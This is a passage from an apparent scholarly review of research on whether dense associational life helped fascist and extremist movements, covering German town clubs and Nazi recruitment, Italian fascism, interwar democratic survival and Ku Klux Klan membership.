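Hostility to outsiders might have led some towns both to form close communities with many clubs and to welcome the Nazis. No opinion surveys showed which towns were hostile, so the researchers used attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 as a stand-in for old antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth had argued in an earlier study that local hatred of Jews persisted for almost six centuries.

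Of the 229 towns, 92 had a documented Jewish community in the Middle Ages. Among these 92, towns that had a medieval pogrom were about 22 percentage points more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and the Nazi vote share in 1928 was about 2 points higher there. Yet these towns had only 0.1 more clubs per 1,000 inhabitants. If antisemitism had produced the link between clubs and Nazis, the pogrom towns should have had clearly more clubs.

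With so few towns, however, the margin of error runs from about 0.7 fewer clubs per 1,000 inhabitants to 0.9 more, and the upper end is over half a standard deviation. The stand-in is also disputed. Guinnane and Hoffman reanalyzed the original pogrom study, which covers 325 places, and found that the link between pogroms and the 1928 Nazi vote depended on a few unusual towns, nearly all in Bavaria.

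*Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* argues that leaving out Bavaria barely changes the pogrom study's results. It adds that when an estimate loses statistical significance, the change in the estimate may itself be due to chance. The statistical point is correct, but in the reply's own figures, leaving out Bavaria halves the estimate for the 1928 vote, and neither that estimate nor the one for attacks in the 1920s is still significant. Satyanath and colleagues relied on these two outcomes to show that medieval pogroms were a good guide to modern antisemitism. Other outcomes, such as attacks on synagogues in 1938, held up well.

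### Gymnasts and singers of the 1860s

An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. If a lottery gave some people free club memberships, and the winners later joined the Nazi Party more often than the losers, the clubs would have to be responsible, because luck alone decided who won. Such lotteries are rare in history, so researchers look for past events that come close to one.

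Satyanath and colleagues used club life in the 1860s to predict each town's club density in the 1920s, then tested whether the predicted density was linked to party entry. For about 155 towns, they combined gymnastics club membership in 1863 with participation in an 1861 singing festival in Nuremberg, which 283 singing societies attended. They adjusted both figures for population before combining them into one score. This method sets aside other reasons for differences in club density by the 1920s.

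The authorities banned gymnastics clubs from 1820 until 1848, and local officials' attitudes partly determined how such restrictions ended. Clubs that formed early tended to last, and many put their founding year in their names. The instrument works only if towns with more gymnasts and singers in the 1860s had more Nazi recruits sixty years later solely because they still had more clubs.

No calculation can prove this. The early gymnasts and singers were often nationalists, and their nationalism might have survived on its own. The researchers reply that it was a liberal nationalism, whose supporters wanted a parliament and a bill of rights. They also found no correlation between the 1860s score and votes for nationalist or xenophobic parties from 1890 to 1912. The result also held when they counted only civic clubs in the 1920s, which exclude gymnasts and choirs. This last check is weaker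 than it seems, because the instrument is still based on the early gymnasts and singers and so still reflects anything else they passed on to their towns.

Class could also explain the correlation. A town with a large educated middle class in 1863 may well have still had one in 1925, and the Nazis drew many of their early members from the upper ranks of the middle class. Controls for taxes and blue-collar workers only partly account for class.

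| Comparison | Ordinary estimate | Estimate using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controls | 0.25 SD | 1.08 SD |
| More controls | 0.28 SD | 0.98 SD |
| More controls, within states | 0.14 SD | 0.73 SD, not significant |

The researchers report that the instrument gives estimates two to four times as large as the ordinary ones. They think measurement error is the likely reason. Random mistakes in counting clubs blur the difference between towns with many clubs and towns with few, which makes the ordinary estimates too small. The 1860s figures count people rather than clubs, so they may capture participation better.

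This explanation is plausible. Suppose that membership is what matters and that any variation in the number of clubs unrelated to membership is random error. The correlation of 0.47 between the number of sports clubs and the number of their members then implies that only about 22 percent (0.47 squared) of the variation in the club count reflects membership. The ordinary estimate would be less than a quarter of the true effect, which is enough to explain the gap.

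However, the instrument's estimates would also be too large if 1860s clubs were linked to Nazi recruitment in some way other than through the clubs of the 1920s. The method attributes the whole link to the 1920s clubs. Since the 1860s figures predict those clubs only moderately well, even a small effect by another route would look like a large effect of clubs. Satyanath and colleagues calculate that their result would lose statistical significance only if more than two-thirds of the instrument's overall effect came by another route. Even so, the larger size of these estimates does not make them stronger evidence.

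When towns are compared only with others in the same state, the instrument is too weak to be of much use. The F-statistic, a common measure of how well an instrument predicts the supposed cause, falls from 14.7 to 5.7, and researchers usually want at least 10. The estimated effect remains large, but an estimate at least that large would arise by chance about 16 times in 100 if clubs had no effect. The instrument's predictive power therefore comes mostly from comparing towns in different states, where regional politics and religion could also explain the result.

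The researchers tried another instrument, based on which towns had sent delegates to the left-wing Democratic Congresses of 1848. This instrument is attractive because few supporters of those congresses would have had any sympathy for Nazi ideas. The estimates were of similar size, but they were not statistically significant because data survive for so few towns.

### How strong hidden causes would have to be

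Since none of these methods can rule out a hidden cause, the researchers also asked how strong one would have to be to overturn their result. The test works as follows:

1. Estimate the link with and without a set of measured characteristics. Note how far the estimate moves and how much better the calculation explains party entry.
2. Assume how much more of the variation in party entry hidden causes could explain.
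3. Choose a number, δ (delta), for the strength of the connection between clubs and hidden causes relative to that between clubs and measured ones. If δ is 0, hidden causes create no bias. If it is 1, economists usually describe the two connections as equally strong.
4. Work out which true effects would fit the data, and raise δ until the original result fails.

Economists usually call a result robust if it fails only when δ is above 1. In a 2014 draft, Satyanath and colleagues put δ at 2.5 or more. In the final article they reported negative values and concluded from them that hidden causes had, if anything, made their estimates too small.

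The econometricians Masten and Poirier (2026) found in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that the δ values in the final article were wrong. Satyanath and colleagues had apparently solved for δ with a formula that holds only when δ is exactly 1. The correct value for all associations is −32, which means that hidden causes would have to be 32 times as strong as the measured ones, and work in the opposite direction, to make the true effect exactly zero.

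This result may not be more reassuring than the original, because hidden causes much too weak to make the effect exactly zero could still make it negative, which would mean that clubs slowed the party's growth. This is possible because the true effect is the solution of a cubic equation, so up to three different effects can fit the same data and the same δ. As δ rises from zero, one solution stays positive, but at 0.59 a separate negative solution appears, so the effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

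The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is how much of the difference in party entry between towns hidden and measured causes could together explain. In the strictest version, they explain all of it. Under a milder rule of thumb, they explain 1.3 times as much as the measured causes alone. The second assumption is a cap on the bias, which rules out true effects very far from the estimate.

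| Assumptions | All clubs | Civic clubs | Military clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest, no cap | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Strictest, bias at most twice the estimate | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Milder, no cap | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Milder, bias at most twice the estimate | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3.06 |

Each figure is the smallest δ at which the true effect could be negative. The cap makes little difference under the strictest assumption. The figure for all clubs reaches 2.83 only with both the cap and the milder assumption, and it falls to 1.48 if the cap is three times the estimate.

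Masten and Poirier prove that without a cap, this figure cannot exceed 1 in any study, so a value below 1 is not a weakness specific to the German study. But 0.59 is low compared with the medians under the same assumptions, which were 0.88 in one sample of results from leading economics journals and 1.0 in another.

The strictest assumption is unrealistic here. The sample of party members includes only about 40 recruits from an average town, so part of the difference between towns is due to chance in which membership cards were sampled, and no hidden cause could explain that part. The milder assumption has no basis in German history either, and capping the bias partly assumes what the test is meant to establish.

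As Masten and Poirier explain, δ compares how much hidden causes matter for clubs with how much they matter for party entry. A hidden cause ten times as strongly connected to both as the measured ones would still have a δ of 1. A δ of 0.59 therefore does not mean that a hidden cause a little over half as strong as the measured ones would be enough. The test also assumes that hidden causes are unrelated to the measured ones, which is hard to believe of lost savings and tax payments. It starts from the estimate of 0.28 SD rather than the more cautious within-state estimate of 0.14 SD.

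The range from 0.59 to 2.83 comes from applying different assumptions to the same data, so the data cannot narrow it. The test therefore does not provide the reassurance Satyanath and colleagues took from it. This matters most for civic clubs. They described the effect of these clubs as "never in doubt" in this test, but under the strictest assumption that result is less secure than the one for military clubs.

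Masten and Poirier did not show that clubs protected towns from the Nazis. If clubs did, some hidden cause must have increased both clubs and Nazi recruitment enough to mask the protection. Regional politics and religion are the best candidates so far, yet the link between clubs and recruitment remains positive within states and in both mainly Catholic and mainly Protestant towns. The year-by-year figures, which control for every permanent feature of a town, also suggest that party members recruited more successfully where there were more clubs. The most likely explanation is therefore that clubs modestly increased Nazi recruitment, although the size of the effect is very uncertain.

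### Replications and neighboring towns

Masten and Poirier also reproduced the study's main estimates from the published data, but their margins of error were sometimes wider. For military clubs within the same state, the margin was more than two and a half times the original, which leaves that estimate barely distinguishable from zero. The estimate for civic clubs within states remained clearly significant.

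Guinnane and Hoffman's critique is broader. They treat the study as an example of persistence research, in which economists trace recent events to causes in the distant past, and argue that such work often neglects what happened in between. *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* accuses them of trying different calculations until the results lost significance. Guinnane and Hoffman's doubts about the stability result do not affect the main finding, but if lasting regional differences explain the link between clubs and Nazis, the main finding is also in doubt.

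The economist Morgan Kelly has done much to publicize another problem with persistence studies: neighboring towns tend to resemble one another, so 229 towns provide less evidence than 229 unrelated cases would. Two things that happen to be common in the same part of the country can then appear significantly linked. This concern applies both to the comparison of clubs and party members in the 1920s and to the instrument from the 1860s.

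Satyanath and colleagues allowed for similarities among towns in the same state, and the margin of error hardly changed. They also report that less than 3 percent of the variation left unexplained by their baseline calculation lay between states. But adding state fixed effects to the fuller set of controls raised the share of variation they could explain from 23 to 37 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Their correction for similarities within states is also unreliable with so few states, and it ignores similarities between towns on opposite sides of a state border.

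### Limits of the club data

Gaps in the directories could exaggerate the link between clubs and party entry. A prosperous town might have had a more thorough directory and also more of the middle-class residents who joined the party early. Some of its apparent advantage in clubs would then come from the fuller directory.

Leaving out religious associations creates a similar risk. It undercounts club life in Catholic towns, where the Nazis recruited fewer people, so the omission alone could produce a positive link between club density and Nazi recruitment. Controlling for the share of Catholics removes much of this problem, but it cannot account for differences in how much social life parishes organized in equally Catholic towns.

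The data also lack political associations, although the researchers did count the Stahlhelm. The researchers can therefore say little about Berman's view that associations with close ties to democratic parties held the Nazis back.

The researchers found usable directories for only 41 percent of the larger towns within Germany's present borders. They identified some of these towns through published lists of archives and the rest by contacting local administrations, and the link appeared in both groups. This makes it less likely that the search method produced the result, but the comparison does not cover towns whose directories had disappeared.

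The most serious limit is that the researchers have only one count of clubs for each town, from the surviving directory closest to 1925. Too few towns had several directories for them to follow changes over time. Evidence that Nazi recruitment sped up in towns that gained clubs and slowed in towns that lost them would make the case for cause and effect much stronger. Repeated counts would also help establish whether clubs were thriving or decaying when the party made its great gains after 1930, since a single count from the mid-1920s cannot show whether those clubs were still meeting in 1932.

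## Comparisons of regions and countries between the wars

The German study covers 229 towns, all in a country whose democracy failed. It can show where the Nazi Party recruited fastest, but not whether countries with many associations were more likely to lose their democracies. Answering that question requires studying places where fascism stayed weak or democracy survived. Researchers who compared regions of Italy, or the few countries where fascism grew strong, mostly agree with Sheri Berman that a rich associational life could help fascists. But those who compared every democracy of the period found that democracies with stronger associations were more likely to survive.

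### Fascism in Putnam's civic regions

Italian fascism was strongest in the north and center of the country. In his interview with Gordon-Farleigh, Dylan Riley recalls that he could not ignore this fact when he began his research, because Putnam had presented the same regions as models of civic health. He also found that the Fascist Party built part of its organization out of the socialist cooperatives there.

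Putnam measured the civic traditions of each Italian region between 1860 and 1920 by combining five figures: membership of mutual aid societies, which insured workers against sickness and old age; membership of cooperatives; the strength of the Socialist and Catholic mass parties; election turnout; and the age of local associations. In 1904 Piedmont, in the north, had more than seven times as many mutual aid societies per inhabitant as Puglia, in the south. In 1915 cooperative membership per head was 18 times higher in Emilia-Romagna than in Molise. Regions with stronger civic traditions had much better governments in the 1980s.

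Putnam's historical figures stop in 1920, two years before Benito Mussolini took power, and his modern ones begin in the 1970s, so the comparison skips the dictatorship. Emilia-Romagna was among the most civic regions in both periods. In 1921 it was also a stronghold of the Fascist squads that attacked socialists and burned their meeting halls. Putnam could still be right about the region, because he studied how well governments worked within a democracy, and a region can govern well under democracy and still produce a movement that ends it.

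In *Making Social Science Work Across Space and Time* (1996), the political scientist Sidney Tarrow questioned Putnam's account of where the political cultures of north and south came from. According to a summary of this review, he agreed that the regional reform of the 1970s turned out differently in north and south because those cultures differed. Tarrow's doubt about origins also applies to fascism. If something else made the north civic, such as its wealth or its large class of wage-earning farm laborers, that could also have made it fascist. North and south differed in so many ways that comparing them provides little more evidence than comparing two towns would, so comparing provinces within the north would be a better test.

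### Riley's theory of hegemony

Riley explains fascism through hegemony, an idea he takes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Communist whom Mussolini imprisoned. A group has hegemony when it convinces others that what serves its interests also serves theirs. Riley's example is the American slogan of the 1950s that what was good for General Motors was good for the country.

In *The Civic Foundations of Fascism in Europe* (2010), Riley argues that fascism arose where associations grew rapidly while the dominant class had only weak political parties. Italy's property owners had unified the country without winning over most of its people, and for decades they let only a small minority vote. Landowners and industrialists cooperated when it suited them but never developed a program for the whole nation. That gave the socialists a chance to lead a national coalition, but in Riley's view they too behaved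 like an interest group. By then associations had drawn many people into public life, but no party offered them a convincing way to govern the country. The Fascists promised a state that would represent the people better than the liberals had.

Riley applied the argument to Spain and Romania as well, where associations had developed differently.

| Country | Who led the growth of associations | Form of fascism |
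|---|---|---|
| Italy | Members themselves, largely independent of the state and elites | Party fascism |
| Spain | Catholic organizers and large landowners, who funded cooperatives and often presided over them | Traditionalist fascism |
| Romania | The state, which set up cooperatives on foreign models | Statist fascism |

Only the Italian associations resemble the self-governing clubs that Tocqueville admired. Riley includes the others because he thinks an organization with mass participation belongs to civil society even if a government or a landlord founded it. This makes his theory broader but harder to compare with research on Germany, where the clubs mostly ran themselves.

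The historian Robert Paxton, who reviewed Riley's book in *Pathways to Fascism*, thinks Riley established beyond doubt that fascism is characteristic of societies where mass participation is new or growing fast. He finds Riley's argument about hegemony too abstract. Riley holds that the left failed to unite partly because it faced no hegemonic elite to unite against, whereas Paxton points to the bitter split between Communists and Socialists. Paxton also notes that Riley leaves out Scandinavia, where a powerful cooperative movement helped Social Democrats keep fascism weak. He concludes that who controls associations may matter more than whether they exist.

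The omission of Scandinavia matters because all three of Riley's countries became dictatorships. He can show that associations grew quickly before each democracy ended, but not how often democracy survived such growth. His only contrasting case is Hungary, where he argues that a strong conservative alliance kept fascism weak. But Hungary was not a democracy either, so it helps explain why fascism was weak, not why democracy survived in other countries.

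### Other explanations for the Italian pattern

By 1921 fascism had spread across the countryside of the Po Valley, where socialist unions and cooperatives were strongest, although Mussolini had predicted in 1919 that it would always be a minority movement and "cannot move beyond the cities." The Fascists may have grown there because associations gave them members and organizers, or because landowners and their allies were fighting the socialists who ran those associations.

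*War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism* (2023), a study of Italian municipalities, supports the second explanation. It treats First World War deaths as a cause of socialist support and as unrelated to earlier local politics. Municipalities that lost more men swung further toward the Socialists in 1919 and were more likely to have a Socialist local government in 1920. These municipalities later had more Fascist branches and violence. War deaths did not create associational life that had developed over a century, so fear of socialism seems to have helped fascism regardless of the number of clubs. But the Socialists depended heavily on unions and cooperatives, so it is hard to separate a reaction against socialism from a reaction against the associations that sustained it.

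Vigano and Bormann (2025), in *Political Violence and Antisystem Voting*, compared how Italian municipalities voted in 1919 and 1921. Where either the far right or the far left had committed violence between the two elections, the Fascists gained support and the Socialists lost it. A Fascist squad that burned down a cooperative could thus win votes for the party without recruiting any of the cooperative's members.

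Riley's point about weak conservative parties has firmer support. Adinolfi (2025), in *The Rise of Mass Parties, Liberal Italy, and the Fascist Dawn (1919–1924)*, argues that Italian conservatives failed to adapt to universal male suffrage after the Socialist and Catholic parties took over the lower house in 1919, and that this failure opened the way for the Fascists. The argument resembles Berman's account of the German middle-class parties, but it does not depend on associations having played a part.

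In *Democracy and Fascism* (2003), the political scientist Spencer Wellhofer tested three theories of fascism against Italian evidence from 1919 to 1921. He reports that the evidence contradicted the theory that fascism was a class movement, supported the theory that people made a rational choice to back it, and was mixed on the civil society theory. His results are therefore less favorable to associations than Putnam's theory would suggest, but more favorable than Riley's would.

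Riley and Wellhofer may disagree partly because they define fascist success differently. Riley mainly studies how the party organized itself and took over local life. Election results are a poor measure of this because the Fascists ran hardly any candidates in 1919, and many of their candidates in 1921 ran on joint lists with liberals and conservatives. Associations could have helped the Fascists find organizers in a province while also helping to keep Socialist and Catholic voters loyal to their own parties. Similarly, the German evidence links clubs more clearly to Nazi Party membership than to votes.

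### The democracies that survived

The political scientists Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning object that arguments about the dark side of civil society rest on a few famous failures. They identified every period of democracy between 1918 and 1939, counting a country as democratic if parties competed for power in elections whose outcome was open. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (2017) reports 44 such periods: 29 in Europe and the former British settler colonies, 14 in Latin America and one in Japan. In 27 of them democracy broke down, and in the other 17 it lasted until 1939 or until a foreign power intervened.

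Cornell, Møller and colleagues (2016), including Staffan Lindberg, tested whether civil society helped democracies survive in *Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period*. They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that asks experts on each country to judge its institutions year by year. They analyzed these with survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a democracy that has lasted until a given year will break down in that year. They found that a vibrant civil society generally helped democracies survive, and that this effect did not depend on party institutionalization. This contradicts Berman's claim that civil society is dangerous where parties are weak.

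In their later book, *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (2020), the first three combined civil society and party institutionalization into one index of the "associational landscape." They treat the two as partial substitutes, which means strong parties can make up for weak associations, as they think happened for a time in Uruguay. According to the abstract of the book's main statistical chapter, democracies with a stronger associational landscape were less likely to break down, even after the researchers controlled for several structural and institutional differences.

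The book treats Germany, Austria and Italy as exceptions to this pattern. An extract in Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience* concedes that dense associations may well have fed anti-democratic movements in all three. It attributes this to defeat in the First World War, or in Italy's case to a victory that seemed wasted. It also cites two older conditions that all three shared, the lack of a prewar tradition of democratic competition for power and the presence of noble landowners, who weakened conservative parties' loyalty to the new system.

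Belgium, Finland and France are the book's "near misses," in which democracy survived a serious challenge. In Belgium the Rexists, a Catholic party with fascist leanings, did well in the 1936 election. The next year their leader, Léon Degrelle, stood in a Brussels by-election against Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland. The Catholic Church and all the other parties, even the Communists, backed van Zeeland, and Degrelle lost badly. The book argues that in all three countries, moderate parties with strong ties to associations contained the extremists in this way.

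France is a poor example of this. According to the same extract, the Depression paralyzed French democracy, probably because parties lacked extensive ties to civil society, and democracy survived because everyone had long been used to it. The extract also expresses doubt that it came close to collapse. If so, France is evidence for the value of a long democratic tradition rather than of associations.

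Finland is a more useful comparison because its democracy was as new as Germany's. In 1932 the Lapua Movement, a nationalist organization that had kidnapped and beaten leftists, began an armed revolt. The conservative president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, had come to office with the movement's support, but he ordered the rebels home in a radio address and the revolt collapsed. Finland's parties and associations may have made him more confident that the country would follow him. Still, the contrast with Hindenburg suggests that a democracy's survival can depend on one officeholder's decision.

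### Old democracies and new ones

Countries with many associations also tended to be rich and to have long been democratic. Cornell and colleagues compare the 27 European countries and former British settler colonies that had a democratic period between the wars, and their table shows how much a long history of democracy matters.

| | Survived | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| **At least ten years of democracy before the First World War** | 12 | 0 |
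| **Less than ten years** | 3 | 12 |

Every older democracy survived, so we cannot tell from these 12 countries whether associations helped. Switzerland and the Netherlands had lively associations, but they were also wealthy and used to settling disputes in parliament, and any one of these might have been enough to preserve democracy. The paper traces both the democratic traditions and the strong associations to deeper causes, above all economic development.

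The other 15 countries provide a better test. Democracy survived in Finland, Sweden and Czechoslovakia. Finland and Sweden had strong associations, as did Czechoslovakia, if its huge Sokol gymnastics movement is a fair guide. Democracy fell in Germany, Austria and Italy, which also had strong associations, and in the remaining nine countries, including Poland, Romania and Spain, where associations were reportedly weaker. Three of the six new democracies with strong associations thus survived, compared with none of the nine with weaker ones.

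That difference would arise by chance only about 4 times in 100. But if Czechoslovakia belongs in the weaker group, the figure rises to about 24 in 100, so the result depends on how one classifies a single country. The result also offers little reassurance about new democracies with many associations, since half of them failed.

Fernandes (2009) compared associations among workers and farmers in several West European countries from the 1870s to the 1970s, without relying on V-Dem. He placed Austria in the strongest group with Sweden and Norway, and Germany in the next group with the Netherlands and Belgium. The ranking covers a century, so Austria's position partly reflects the years after 1945. Even so, like the V-Dem data, it does not separate the countries that lost their democracies from those that kept them.

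### Democracies from 1900 to 2010

The interwar years contain too few democracies for a precise estimate. Some of the political scientists who designed the V-Dem ratings therefore examined 204 periods of democracy between 1900 and 2010, of which 83 ended in breakdown. They rated civil society by how many independent organizations a country had and how actively its citizens took part in them. At the bottom of the scale, the state controls most organizations. They counted anti-democratic groups as well as democratic ones.

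| Difference between democracies | Estimated yearly risk of breakdown |
|---|---|
| One SD more participation in civil society | 68% lower |
| One SD more party institutionalization | 45% lower |
| Income per head of $4,000 instead of $2,000 | 49% lower |
| Economy shrinking by 10% | 56% higher |

In this sample, about 2 percent of democracies broke down in an average year. At that rate, a democracy has a one-in-three chance of breaking down within 20 years. Cutting the yearly risk by 68 percent would reduce this to about one in eight. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the experts' ratings, the estimated reduction for civil society fell only slightly, to 63 percent, but the one for parties fell to 14 percent.

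They also tested Berman's and Riley's theory by asking whether an active civil society was harmful in countries with weak parties. They found no sign of this and concluded that Germany and Italy were exceptions. Civil society did not clearly reduce the risk that a democracy would end in civil war, perhaps because associations in a deeply divided country can supply both sides.

The proposed explanation is that the prospect of strikes, protests and lost elections deters people from trying to seize power where citizens are well organized. In Slovakia in the 1990s, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar harassed journalists and defied the Constitutional Court. Before the 1998 election, opposition parties formed an alliance while civic groups registered young voters, monitored state television and watched the polls. Parties opposed to Mečiar won nearly 60 percent of the vote and replaced his government.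 However, Slovakia had a fairly low rating for participation in civil society, and these groups organized for a political purpose. The case is therefore better evidence for the effect of civic campaigns than for that of a dense network of ordinary clubs.

Civil society ratings hardly changed within a single democratic period. The researchers take this as evidence that breakdowns did not cause the low ratings, since associations had usually been weak long before the crisis. But it also means the estimate comes almost entirely from comparing different countries. It does not show that a country becomes safer when it gains associations, which is what matters to people who want to rebuild them.

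In *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, Joep van Lit (2026) used the same ratings to study 50 cases since 1990 in which elected leaders began to dismantle democracy, as in Hungary and Venezuela. To test the effect of civil society, he matched each case with a democracy in the same part of the world whose courts and legislature had been about as strong for two years but which then stayed democratic. If civil society protects democracies, it should have been stronger in the countries that stayed democratic, but van Lit found no significant difference.

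At most 50 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so this does not refute the longer study. The threat was also different. A coup gives citizens an obvious moment to resist, but an elected leader who weakens the courts step by step may not.

Only one of van Lit's 21 comparisons, on ideological polarization, gave a consistently significant result. Democracies were safer where disagreements over major issues led to fewer serious clashes. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 comparisons, but this one held up in all six versions of the calculation. In *Polarization Fragmentation and Deconsolidation*, Kaftan and Bormann studied 25 European democracies between the wars and found that, where there were few parties, democracy was in danger both when the parties were very far apart and when voters could hardly tell them apart. Clubs divided into hostile camps, like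 those of Weimar Germany, might therefore harm democracy by increasing polarization, even in a country with a high civil society rating.

### Problems with the ratings

Experts who now rate Poland's associations as they were in 1925 know that a coup took place in 1926. They may remember the weaknesses that seemed to explain it and give civil society a lower score than they would have given at the time. The V-Dem researchers correct for disagreement among experts, but this cannot remove a bias that all the experts share. Germany's associations still count as strong even though its democracy collapsed, so hindsight does not explain every score. But even a small bias across dozens of countries could make associations look more protective of democracy than they were.

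Part of the result also follows from how the scale is defined. A country scores low if the state controls many of its organizations, and a government that does this is often already undermining democracy. A count of clubs in old town directories does not have this problem.

The measure of parties is a poor test of Berman's and Riley's argument. It records whether a country's parties in general have permanent organizations, local branches, clear programs and disciplined members of parliament, and it includes parties that oppose democracy. Weimar Germany had some of the best-organized parties in the world, including the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre. Berman and Riley were concerned with the weakness of the middle-class parties, which a national average can hide.

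Few interwar democracies combined strong associations with weak middle-class parties, so an analysis of 44 periods could easily miss a real danger in that combination. Germany, Austria and Italy are among the few cases where Berman and Riley would have expected trouble, so calling these countries exceptions is weaker evidence against their argument than it seems.

### How both findings can be true

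The German study compared towns that shared a president, an army and a constitution. If associations also made a coup less likely, for example because commanders feared a general strike, every town would have benefited equally, so comparing towns could not detect this effect.

Comparisons of countries can miss effects of clubs that were too small to threaten a government. Denmark's Nazis may have recruited more easily in towns with many clubs, but they won only 1.9 percent of the vote in 1939. On the day Hitler became chancellor, three of Denmark's four main parties agreed on a package of measures against the Depression, and the established parties kept their voters. A study of which democracies fell would therefore not show any help that clubs gave the Danish Nazis.

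Democracies also ended in different ways. Generals seized power in Poland and Lithuania in 1926, and the king of Yugoslavia abolished parliament in 1929. The extract in Democracy Digest describes elites in such countries imposing dictatorship without much resistance from below. Stronger associations might have made this harder. In Germany and Italy, conservatives handed power to leaders whose mass movements made them worth bargaining with, and associations could help build such movements. Riley limits his theory to fascism, which he thinks requires a highly mobilized civil society, and does not extend it to dictatorship in general.

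Riley also stresses how fast associations grew, while the V-Dem ratings used by Cornell's group measure how strong they were in a given year. Romania's cooperatives could multiply within a generation and still leave the country with a weaker civil society than Denmark's. Rapid growth may be risky because it brings people into politics before parties can represent them, and the same number of associations may be much safer once parties do. If that is right, a country that rebuilt its associations quickly would face a risk that cannot be estimated from the Danish record or from the average effect across all democracies.

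Applying the method used for Germany to Finland or Belgium would help to test this account. If the Lapua Movement or the Rexists also recruited faster in towns with more clubs, then associations helped such movements even in democracies that survived, and something else must explain why those democracies survived and Germany's did not. If the two movements did not recruit faster in those towns, then something about Germany's clubs or parties made its associations unusually useful to extremists.

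## Evidence from the United States, Sierra Leone, Rwanda and India

Studies of organized groups outside Europe have used secret Ku Klux Klan membership lists in the United States, colonial rules about chiefs in Sierra Leone, rainfall on Saturdays in Rwanda and comparisons of similar cities in India. All four cases differ from Weimar Germany. The Klan never took over the American government, chiefs in Sierra Leone already held power, Rwandans had to attend their meetings, and the research on India concerns riots rather than the end of democracy.

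### How the Ku Klux Klan recruited

The first Klan terrorized freed slaves and their allies after the American Civil War and had disappeared by the mid-1870s. William J. Simmons, a former preacher in Georgia, founded the second in 1915. It admitted only native-born white Protestants, who swore to uphold white supremacy, and it opposed Catholics, Jews and immigrants as well as Black Americans. It took part in elections but was anti-democratic in that it rejected equal rights. Estimates of its membership in the mid-1920s range from 1.5 million to 4 million. The highest come from Klan leaders, who had reason to exaggerate.

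Simmons already belonged to six fraternal orders, societies like the Freemasons whose members met in lodges, performed rituals and often insured one another. He gave the Klan the same features, including life insurance. Its recruiters commonly approached Masons and Protestant ministers first, and often let ministers join for free. A minister could vouch for the Klan to his whole congregation, and lodge members were used to paying dues and keeping secrets. Some lodges did not welcome the Klan, and several state Masonic leaders condemned it.

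The Klan stayed small for five years, until Simmons made a deal with two publicists, Edward Clarke and Elizabeth Tyler, in June 1920. They sent out more than 1,000 paid recruiters, called Kleagles, and told them to play on whichever prejudice was strongest locally. A new member paid $10, of which the Kleagle kept $4 and passed the rest up to his superiors. The member also had to pay $6.50 for an official robe that cost about $2 to make. *Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt 2012) compares the Klan to a multi-level marketing company and attributes most of its growth to this sales force. A draft of the article estimated that the leader of the Indiana Klan, D. C. Stephenson, received nearly $2.5 million a year in 2006 dollars.

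Lodges may explain why the Klan's salesmen signed up members so quickly. They cannot explain the timing of its rise, because they had flourished for decades before 1920. Fryer and Levitt did not compare towns with many lodges to towns with few, so their study provides no estimate like the German one of how much faster the Nazi Party grew where there were more clubs.

Scholars also disagree about whether other fraternal lodges were still thriving at the Klan's peak. Fryer and Levitt place that peak in the same years as that of similar fraternal orders. Hernandez, in *Brotherhood in the Invisible Empire*, writes that other fraternities had begun to falter by then and that American tastes were changing. If he is right, the Klan may have attracted men who were tired of their old lodges, much as Heilbronner thought the Nazis benefited from the decay of clubs in the Black Forest.

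### Who joined the Klan

Fryer and Levitt collected the names of more than 55,000 Klan members, mostly from Pennsylvania and the Denver area, and matched some of them to census records. Klansmen were more likely than other men to have been born in the United States, and slightly more likely to be able to read. Professionals were overrepresented in some places, such as Bowling Green, Ohio, but underrepresented in Pennsylvania and in Athens, Georgia. Seven Klansmen served on Bowling Green's police force, probably making up most or all of it. The Pennsylvania files survive partly because a burglar stole them from a Klan leader and somebody left them at the state police headquarters.

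In *Pure Americanism*, Ang and Chinoy (2026) have since assembled about 126,000 names from 30 states. The average member had an occupation in the 69th percentile for income, and police officers, public administrators and medical professionals were especially common. As in Marburg, these were not the isolated people Kornhauser expected to find in a mass movement.

Veterans were about one and a half times as common in the Klan as in the population. To test whether military service caused this, Ang and Chinoy used the First World War draft lottery, which gave each registered man a random place in the call-up order. White men drafted because of the lottery were about twice as likely to join the Klan as similar men from the same draft board. The draft had no significant effect on whether men joined the Freemasons, the Knights of Pythias or the Sons of the American Revolution, so it had not simply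 made them more likely to join organizations in general. Ang and Chinoy suggest that patriotic indoctrination and the company of nativist soldiers changed these men's beliefs.

The effect also spread to men who had not served. Klan membership rose among men who lived at the same address as a conscript, and on streets where the lottery had taken more men. This is the best American evidence for recruitment through personal contact. But the contact took place at home and among neighbors, so recruiters may have needed lodges less than their methods suggest.

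### What the Klan changed

Using county membership figures from Indiana and Pennsylvania, Fryer and Levitt concluded that the Klan was mainly a social club with a very successful sales scheme, and that it had little effect on politics or on where people lived. The Klan had about 162,000 members in Indiana in 1925, or 18 percent of those eligible, and collapsed there after a court convicted Stephenson of murder that November. If the Klan had a strong independent influence, voting and migration should have changed as it rose and changed back when it fell.

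The researchers found no convincing sign that the Klan drove out Black or foreign-born residents. In Pennsylvania, for example, the foreign-born share fell faster in Klan counties, but it had already been doing so before the Klan arrived. In a 2011 draft, they also reported that lynchings of Black Americans were falling while the Klan grew.

The results for voting are less clear than their conclusion suggests. In Indiana, the Republican share of the vote for Congress rose 2.2 points more between 1920 and 1924 in counties where Klan membership was 10 percentage points higher. At the state's average membership, that would be about 4 points, which could decide a close election. But the estimate is about half as large without controls for population, and there is no similar pattern in Pennsylvania.

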